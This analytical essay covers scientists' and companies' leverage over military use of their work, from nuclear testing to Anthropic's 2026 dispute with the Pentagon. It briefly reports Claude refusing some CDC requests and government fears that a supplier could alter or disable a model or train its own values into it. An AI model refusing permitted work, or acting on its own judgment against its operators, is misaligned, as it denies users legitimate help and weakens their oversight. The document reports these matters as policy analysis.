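His administration made the case anyway. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, quotes Thomas DiNanno, an Under Secretary of State, who said in February 2026 that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their own moratoria. DiNanno and a colleague accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020 and trying to hide it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion inside a large cavity to muffle the seismic signal.

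Whether China tested is hard to judge. The United States holds that the moratorium and the treaty forbid any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The smallest such tests release so little energy that distant instruments may not detect them or distinguish them from a chemical explosion or an earthquake. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), calls the data on the 2020 event inconclusive. On-site inspectors might have settled the matter, but the treaty provides for them only after it enters into force, which the United States and eight other countries are holding up. For now, the US government, which wants to match China's tests, also decides whether China has tested.

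If "equal basis" means tests as small as these, the directors' report might even help Trump. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), Jill Hruby, who has run both Sandia and NNSA, thinks such tests would provide additional information but are not needed for stewardship. That is close to the law's category of tests that are unnecessary but might have value. A president who wanted such a test could truthfully say that the laboratories expected to learn from it.

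### Why no test had followed by December 2026

More than a year after the instruction, the United States had not announced a nuclear explosive test. In a February 2026 memo, the NNSA told staff to carry out the President's directive on testing but left the next steps "TBD" (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). The budget request that spring had no line for nuclear tests (Exchange Monitor, 2026, *Morning Briefing*). On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In October Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pressing China to agree to such visits, which could provide some of the evidence that seismometers cannot.

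The administration has not dropped the idea of resuming explosive nuclear testing. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, argued in August that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to do so.

Practical difficulty alone does not explain the delay in testing. NNSA would need two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented test, but only six to ten months for a simple one. If officials had begun preparing a simple test in November 2025, they could have been ready by September 2026.

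The experts may have had some influence. CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* reported in November 2025 that Wright, Williams and laboratory officials planned to dissuade the White House from conducting explosive tests. *DOE spokesperson* (Salem, 2025) reported that the Energy Department said no Oval Office meeting with Trump was planned. Both reports could be true, because CNN's sources described a meeting with the White House and National Security Council, which Trump would not have to attend.

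Wright's "system tests" look like substituted compliance, this time with the President's instruction. Trump had seemed to ask for nuclear tests, and Wright offered weaker tests that the government was doing anyway. Trump may have meant only those tests, in which case nobody changed his mind. But DiNanno's later explanation referred to tests with a nuclear yield, so by the following spring two parts of the administration were interpreting the instruction differently.

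The yearly reports probably helped Wright and the senators, who could cite a finding the laboratories had repeated for decades. In Dahl's sense, the reports may have made restraint somewhat more likely. No one can say by how much, because Congress and the public also opposed testing, and an American test would have invited Russia and China to follow. Nobody in the administration treated the finding as a bar to testing. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026) that decisions about testing "are made by" the President as Commander in Chief (*NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity*).

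### A proposal to give the finding legal force

The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes a law that would make an expert finding binding. Before each test, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration would have to certify that simulation could not achieve the test's objectives and that those objectives were important enough to end the moratorium. Congress would receive public and secret versions of the certificate. The yearly reports are now entirely secret, so the public must rely on what officials and senators choose to disclose.

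This would make the assessment a real condition, since the President could not test unless the expert certified the need. It would also rule out a test meant only to impress China. But the head of NNSA is a poor choice of judge, because the President appoints that official and can dismiss one who refuses to sign. The laboratory directors would be somewhat better because they work for the contractors that run the laboratories, but those contractors depend on NNSA for their money. The second part of the certificate is also a political judgment, which physicists have no special authority to make.

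The memo suggests a presidential directive as a fallback if Congress does not act, but a president who wanted to test could revoke it the same day. Even a statute might not prevent a test. NNSA's planning document, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, says the President can declare a national emergency and waive the "applicable statutory and regulatory restrictions" on a test.

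## Scientists who refused to work on weapons

A president who waives the legal restrictions on a nuclear test still needs people to build and detonate the device, so scientists can back a condition by threatening to refuse the work. The petitioners of July 1945 made no such threat, but other scientists have refused weapons work or said they would refuse it.

### What a threat to leave is worth

Consider a state that weighs only costs. Let A be what it would cost the state to accept the scientists' condition, p the chance that they really leave if it refuses, and L the loss if they do. The state accepts when

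A < p × L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 10 by accepting the scientists' conditions, in whatever unit it uses to compare delay, money and military advantage, and that it puts the chance of a walkout if it refuses at 0.3. While the weapon is unfinished, the state would lose 100 from a walkout. The expected loss from refusing is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the state accepts. Once the weapon works, soldiers can use it without its designers, and the loss from a walkout falls to 2. The expected loss from refusing is then only 0.6, which is less than the loss from accepting.

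| Situation (A = 10 throughout) | p | L | p × L | Does the state accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon unfinished | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Weapon finished | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | No |
| Weapon finished, walkout certain | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Weapon unfinished, but other people can do most of the work | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | No |

Before the weapon is finished, any probability of a walkout (p) above 0.1 is enough to make the state accept the scientists' condition. Afterwards, even a certain walkout would do the state too little harm to change its decision. A state that accepted the condition when its loss from a walkout (L) was 100 therefore has good reason to break its word when L is 2, so scientists are safest if they get what they asked for before they hand over the work. Most of the 1945 demands, however, were about how the government would use the bomb, and a government can keep or break that kind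 of promise only once it has the bomb.

Myerson's measure of a threat subtracts the chance that the threatener would carry it out even if the demand were met. A pacifist who would never work on a weapon stays away whether or not the state accepts the condition, so the state gains nothing by accepting, and p is effectively zero for that person.

The state can also lower p, for example by stopping the scientists from talking to one another. L can include lost votes or prestige as well as lost work, so some refusers have more leverage than their jobs alone would give them.

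### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos from Britain because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and Rotblat asked to go home. He recalled forty years later, in *Rotblat Account*, that the end of the German project had removed his whole purpose in being there.

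Rotblat asked the government only for permission to leave. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily refuted the allegations from the dates. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

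In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. By the model, his timing was good, because the first test was almost seven months away and the Army still needed its physicists. But the Army could spare one of them, and Rotblat was ordered to keep quiet, so his reason could not spread to the others.

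Both before he left and long afterward, Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether their predictions would come true, and thought they should join the debate about the bomb's use only after the test. By then the Army would need them much less. Others feared for their careers or expected the bomb to save American lives. Richard Feynman later said, in an interview that Byers cites, that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

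Byers also notes that the pace was slower in Chicago, where the scientists had largely solved their main problems and had begun to discuss the postwar world. So the scientists with time to organise had already finished most of their work, while those the Army most needed were too busy.

Even a large walkout might not have persuaded Washington to accept a condition. In March 1945 Groves and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would not remove "the necessity for going ahead". Groves said that flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. A was very high for these officials. If many designers had left with Rotblat, however, they might have delayed the bomb past the end of the war even if Washington had accepted no condition.

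### Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

After Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the longtime head of the secret police, in charge of the Soviet bomb project. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was one of two scientists on the nine-member committee that Beria led. On 3 October 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin, complaining of Beria's rudeness and asking to be released. Stalin did not reply. On 25 November Kapitsa wrote again, comparing Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He wanted one plan under one decision-maker and proposed that administrators' orders require a scientist's signature. Since most of the committee disagreed with him, he asked again to leave.

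According to The New York Review of Books, Kapitsa became known in the West as a man who had refused to work on the bomb, but his letters don't support this. He told Stalin that the project was badly organised and suggested how to build the bomb faster and more cheaply. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, argues that the resignation may have been mere rhetoric and that Kapitsa was really asking for more power. The signature rule was a conditional demand with scientists as the judges, but it covered the running of the project, not the use of the weapon.

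Kapitsa had some reason to expect success. In the spring of 1943 he had sent similar complaints about the slow production of his machines for making liquid oxygen, which the air force and the explosives industry needed. Within about a month the government created a new department and put him in charge. He had invented the machines, so it would have been hard to replace him.

The bomb project depended much less on Kapitsa. Igor Kurchatov was already directing the research and pursuing several methods at once, and the project's leaders gave similar tasks to two separate groups. Kapitsa seems to have thought this wasteful, but it also meant that the project could continue without any one scientist. Stalin would also have given up a lot by accepting Kapitsa's terms, which gave scientists a veto over Beria. With a high A and a low L, Stalin had little reason to bargain.

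In December Stalin granted Kapitsa's request to leave the bomb project and ignored the rest. According to Kurchatov's notes, the discussion at a meeting with Stalin a month later covered the usefulness of Kapitsa's work and misgivings about whom he and three other physicists were really working for. Stalin promised the project all the help it needed. In August 1946 the government dismissed Kapitsa from the oxygen department and from his own institute, officially because of defects in his oxygen machines. Rivals in the oxygen industry had wanted him out for their own reasons, but Kozhevnikov thinks Beria was probably behind the dismissal, though no document proves it. Kapitsa did research at his country house until Beria fell from power in 1953, four years after the Soviet Union got the bomb.

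### The Göttingen declaration

On 4 April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, told a press conference that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery (quoted in Schwarz, *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, 1989). He wanted them for the new West German army, the Bundeswehr. Eight days later eighteen physicists and chemists, among them Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, replied in the newspapers. They wrote that each tactical bomb would have an effect similar to that of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima (English text in University of Göttingen, *The Manifesto*). They thought a small country like theirs would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up nuclear weapons of every kind, and said that none of them was willing to help make, test or use such weapons.

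The refusal gave Adenauer little reason to change his policy. The eighteen would not have worked on a bomb whatever he decided, so giving way would not have regained him their labour. He did not need it either, because the quickest way to arm the Bundeswehr was with American warheads, which required no German physicists. The Paris treaties already restricted the manufacture of nuclear weapons in West Germany, and the British Foreign Secretary told Parliament that week that his government stood by them (Hansard, 1957). The eighteen could not block weapons from abroad, although a London weekly headed its comment *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (The Spectator, 1957).

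Adenauer had reason to fear losing votes, because the scientists were famous and an election was five months away. Their declaration dominated the front pages. In May, according to minutes published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, his party's executive heard about an unpublished poll in which 67 per cent disagreed with the party on whether to stop nuclear tests.

*Protest der Physiker* (Lorenz, 2011) describes how Adenauer dealt with the Göttingen declaration. Within a week he hosted five of the signers at the chancellery. Heisenberg refused to come. Adenauer's staff had planned the meeting down to the seating. Two generals used a world map to explain the military problems of doing without nuclear weapons, and during a break an official walked with each scientist in the garden. Adenauer then suggested a joint statement, as if the idea had just occurred to him, and his press chief, Felix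 von Eckardt, produced a draft.

The scientists obtained some changes, but the final text, which five of the appeal's signers endorsed by name, left out their central claim that West Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons. It presented the appeal as addressed to every country, starting with West Germany only because the scientists were its citizens. Eckardt announced that the Bundeswehr would not receive nuclear weapons for the next eighteen to twenty-four months, but Lorenz points out that no final decision on acquiring them was due in that period anyway. The government had given the scientists a substitute for what they asked.

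The party also had the support of a physicist, Pascual Jordan, who had helped found quantum mechanics with Born and Heisenberg. He wrote a pamphlet against the declaration, and 100,000 copies were published. He argued that physicists were on average less qualified to judge defence policy than a citizen who read the newspaper every day. The party gave him a promising place on its list of candidates, and he sat in parliament for four years without making a speech.

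Adenauer won the election with 50.2 per cent of the vote, and the scientists lost leverage, just as they would have after delivering a weapon. In March 1958, while the promise was still in force, his party used its majority to pass a resolution to equip the Bundeswehr with "the most modern weapons". By 1963 the Bundeswehr had launchers for American nuclear warheads, which it could fire only if both governments agreed.

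West Germany never acquired a nuclear bomb, and speakers at anniversaries have often given the eighteen some of the credit. Lorenz considers this a clear exaggeration. In 1958 Charles de Gaulle ended talks about building bombs jointly with West Germany and Italy, and the United States did not want West Germany to have independent control of nuclear weapons. Lorenz thinks the declaration influenced the government for a few months at most. It may have influenced public opinion more, which could have made later governments more cautious, but the allies' opposition is enough to explain why there was no German bomb.

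### The pledge to refuse missile defence money

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures from academics who promised "neither to solicit nor accept" money from Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty members at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985, as had 75 per cent at Princeton.

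The timing was favourable because SDI was still a research programme with no finished weapon. But the programme did not need most of the signers. Simon Worden, an assistant to its director, replied that very little of its research was basic and that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed. According to Physics Today, the director of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had some interest in SDI contracts. Those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, which were much closer to the programme's needs than most academic physics.

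Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had more to withhold, but they seldom controlled where their funding came from, and for some of them signing a pledge might have meant promising to resign. About a dozen prominent scientists sponsored a letter for them to sign instead, which urged Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Some of the academics who signed the pledge gave up very little, because they were unlikely to have applied for SDI money. They included the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar and the particle theorist Steven Weinberg.

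The boycott was therefore weak as a threat to withhold labour, but its organisers also wanted to persuade the public and Congress to oppose SDI. In the text reproduced by APS, the signers objected that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to the programme while it was seeking support in Congress. A refusal by someone who would never have applied still serves this purpose, because it shows a senator what physicists think. But the boycott went further than most physicists wanted. In a telephone poll of 549 physicists for the Union of Concerned Scientists, 62 per cent opposed deployment and 23 per cent favoured it, but 77 per cent supported basic laboratory research on missile defence.

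The Pentagon did not give way. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defence, had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he was not keen to fund outspoken critics of the department's aims, even for basic research. An official with that view would hardly have seen the critics' refusal as a loss. The United States never deployed the defence that Reagan had proposed, but it had enough reasons not to without the boycott. The boycott may have added to the doubts in Congress, but nobody can say how much.

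### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract to work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to help analysts identify objects in drone footage. Google tried to conceal its role behind another contractor, but journalists revealed it in March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter that said Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to cancel the contract. Nearly a dozen resigned, according to The Intercept (2018). On 1 June Google announced that it would continue the work until March 2019 but not renew the contract. It then published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

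The employees probably did change Google's decision. Managers had defended the contract, but they reversed course after three months of protest. It was worth only $9 million, though they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. The staff were not the only source of pressure, since more than 700 academics had also written to object and the publicity was bad for the company. Still, Google's position fits the model well, because it lost little immediate revenue by giving up Maven, and its engineers were valuable and could easily find other jobs.

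L was much smaller for the Pentagon. Over 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017 (Fortune (2018)). In March 2019 Google told its staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service (The Intercept (2019)). Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier. The employees had bound Google for a while, but the military kept its programme.

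No outside body judged whether Google kept its pledge on weapons, and the company could rewrite it at will. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes how Google replaced its principles on 4 February 2025 with vaguer ones that omitted the pledge. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security (quoted in Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons*). The argument is serious, but Google could have made it in 2018, when it adopted the pledge.

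By 2026, Google's staff had less bargaining power than they'd had during the dispute over Maven. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, gave several reasons to the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Layoffs had made workers less secure, and technology companies now thought that AI might replace some of their engineers, which would weaken the staff's position further. Google had also shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after Maven, so employees found it harder to organise. In 2026, close to 600 of them signed a letter against a new classified contract with the Pentagon, but Google went ahead with it.

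## Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI

Google's employees had to persuade their own managers before anyone could present a condition to the Pentagon. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, set limits on military use itself and wrote them into its terms. A limit in a supplier's contract is a conditional demand that gives more leverage than a petition, because the supplier can refuse to sell.

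American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

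Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced these limits through safeguards built into Claude, but Lin found that for military work the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The company would probably have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the department's position a general rule in a memorandum on AI strategy, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, accepting Anthropic's prohibitions would have meant making an exception to a new policy.

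Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been trading draft contract language with Emil Michael, an under secretary, since December. On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic believed the department's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit.

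### A condition on weapons and none on surveillance

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objected that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist yet. The department had not accepted his offer to work with it on reliability.

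The weapons limit barred the department from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons unless the technology was reliable enough and proper guardrails were in place. Amodei did not specify an error rate, a test or anyone to decide when those conditions had been met. Anthropic would have been the judge by default, since it would have had to agree to any change in the contract. The July 1945 petition had the opposite fault, because it left the judgment to Truman. The department could fairly complain that it could not tell how much reliability would be enough, but it could have asked for a test instead of demanding that Anthropic drop the limit.

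The condition was also easy to miss. Amodei's explanation includes it, but the contract, as Lin describes it, prohibited the use without stating any condition. An official who read only the contract would have thought the ban was permanent.

Amodei attached no condition to the limit on surveillance. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that it is legal only where the law has fallen behind the technology. He cited the government's ability to buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A better model would make this problem worse, so technical progress would not remove his objection.

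The remark about the law need not be read as a condition that would end the limit once Congress acted. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Amodei called on Congress to set formal rules. But if Congress passed the kind of law he wanted, it would forbid the surveillance, and Anthropic's clause would merely repeat it. In his emails to the department, he also raised a technical concern that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Better engineering could resolve that concern, but the main objection would remain.

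Michael's account makes both limits seem less fixed. He said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it to mean that a company would be approving military operations one by one, and he used it as his main evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto. A flat prohibition would have been less flexible, but it would not have required officers to call a supplier during a crisis.

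### The supply-chain-risk designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this last order.

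On 2 March, in a memo supporting the designation, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, citing two laws. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and that same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The government's case

Hegseth's first argument was that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that within those limits the commander in chief and the American people should decide, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, Anthropic was adding its own rules to the law, and voters could not remove the people who wrote them. In a post quoted by the Free Press Journal, the department said more bluntly that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

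The second argument was about operational control. Michael wrote in his memo of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later appeals ruling at length, links the incident to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. The government also cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

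In court, the government's lawyers stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. They argued instead that the company could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into the next version. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, they said at a July hearing that AI models are so large and opaque that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

This argument is better than the one it replaced. The department will want new versions of the model, which Anthropic trains, and a company that openly puts its values into a contract might also put them into a model. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at an appeals hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the worry applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's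 technology was no riskier than any other. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

The government's third objection was to a private company having a veto over military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Even if the company never used such a power, commanders would have to plan for the possibility that it might.

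### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to any particular operation. Before the designation, he had told the department that the company did not object to the operation an Anthropic executive had asked about. He also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. A supplier that helps its customer replace it has no veto in any ordinary sense, though it could still cause trouble if no replacement were good enough.

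Amodei also told Michael, in an email of 15 January, that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. This is a strong argument for the limit on weapons but a much weaker one for the limit on surveillance, which depends mostly on a view about democracy, a subject on which engineers have no special authority.

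Anthropic's evidence on operational control went largely unanswered. Its models do not change once installed. The department and its cloud providers test each new version, and the department decides whether to use it. The disease-control agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, which had stricter safeguards, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The company also pointed out that the government's conduct contradicted its claims. Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret clearance, after eighteen months of vetting, while the limits were in its terms. In a single meeting, Hegseth had threatened both to exclude Claude as a danger and to requisition it as essential. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory".

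### What the courts protected

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the two laws Hegseth had cited require challenges to be filed in different courts. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the two designations. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law meant to counter covert sabotage.

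Lin protected Anthropic's freedom to argue for its terms in public, but did not require the government to accept them. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her March injunction did not require the department to keep using Claude, and her August ruling left agencies free to end their contracts by lawful means.

On 8 April, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

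| | Judge Lin, August | Appeals court in Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth cited | A provision of 2010 on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
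| Must the department accept the limits? | No | No |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The appeals judges did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Bot Mutiny quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company might have no kill switch, but said that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

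The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive, and the evidence supports both readings. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose first when Anthropic insisted on its terms, then when it claimed a role in approving operations, and finally as it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Katsas emphasised the part about the terms, and Lin the part about the press. Lin also found it significant that the limits had caused no alarm for two years, but the department had asked Anthropic to drop them only in the last few months of that period. Her better evidence is that officials threatened the designation only after the dispute became public, and announced it the day after Amodei's statement.

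Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and subversion, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint, calling the law, as the majority read it, "a potentially coercive mechanism." CCIA is a trade association for technology companies that had backed Anthropic in the case.

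On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said it would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

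If the September ruling stands, the state can penalize a supplier for setting a condition. Most of the earlier cases raised the question of what the state would lose by ignoring its scientists, but here the supplier had more to lose. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Another company could keep its views on AI safety but decide that writing them into a contract was too expensive.

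### OpenAI, Google and their employees

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the announcements on 27 February, according to Huamani. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. His judgment deserves somewhat less weight because he was a rival who had just lost the customer. Hegseth's January memorandum is a more neutral reason to doubt the safety layer, since it required "any lawful use" in every AI contract, which leaves little room for a clause stricter than the law. A technical safeguard that blocked some requests could in principle restrain the military more than Anthropic's clause did, but only if the Pentagon could not have it removed.

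On 26 February, more than 100 Google workers asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for restrictions similar to Anthropic's on military use of its Gemini models, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. In Lin's court, 38 people working on AI argued that the punishment would discourage experts from debating the technology's risks.

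The February letter to Dean was potentially important despite having only a hundred signatures. Hegseth could refuse Anthropic's terms because he had other suppliers. If Google and OpenAI had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, do without the leading American models, or try to compel the companies.

### Whose AI the military uses

Amodei put Anthropic's demand to Hegseth in person three days before Hegseth acted, after months of emails with Michael. The demand therefore had none of the delivery problems that scientists faced in 1945.

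Hegseth also seems to have understood the limits, at least in private. In public, he and Trump described them as an attempt to run the armed forces, and neither mentioned in his post that the limit on weapons depended on reliability. Harrison and Arneson had similarly dropped the conditions from the Chicago scientists' demands. The omission probably mattered less this time, because the officials who made the decision had already heard the limits in full.

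Amodei said his condition on weapons had not been met. Hegseth's recorded answer on 24 February was that other suppliers did not raise the issue, which is not evidence that their models were reliable enough.

The limits probably never changed what the military did with AI. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not been a barrier to the use of its models. He meant this to reassure the department, but it also implies that the limits had not stopped anything the department had tried to do. They might have stopped something later. The department's effort to remove them suggests that it expected them to matter, just as American officials' effort to end Britain's consent clause suggested that the clause had some force. But Hegseth objected to any private limit in principle, so he might have fought as hard over one that never constrained the military.

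The dispute changed whose AI the military uses. By 10 September, 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, according to its technology chief (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow. Amodei had made this easier by promising to keep Claude available during the transition. The promise supported his claim that he was not holding the military hostage, but it also reduced what the department would lose by refusing his terms.

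Anthropic still had some bargaining power. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that he thought both sides could agree on a contract, although it is unclear from the email who had made concessions. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, and discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos at about that time. So parts of the government wanted the newest model enough to deal with a company that the government had labelled a risk. In the bargaining model used earlier for walkouts, each new AI model that competitors cannot match increases what the state loses by going without it, until competitors catch up.

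Hegseth was demanding permission for every lawful use, but a government may not use all the permission it has. If the Pentagon has kept other companies' models out of fully autonomous weapons, its own doubts about their reliability would be enough to explain it. Its restraint would then match Anthropic's limits only by coincidence, and would last only as long as the doubts did.

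## If-then red lines for frontier AI

Amodei never named a test that would show when AI models were reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. AI safety researchers had already designed a kind of promise that depends on such tests. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, it will hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. He had helped develop the commitments the year before, and he disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic.

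### Tripwires, tests and safeguards

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He calls this capability a tripwire. The amateur would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Karnofsky suggests that a model should count as crossing the tripwire if its coaching would give such a person more than a 10 per cent chance of success. The developer could then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, and would probably have to pause development as it got close to the tripwire.

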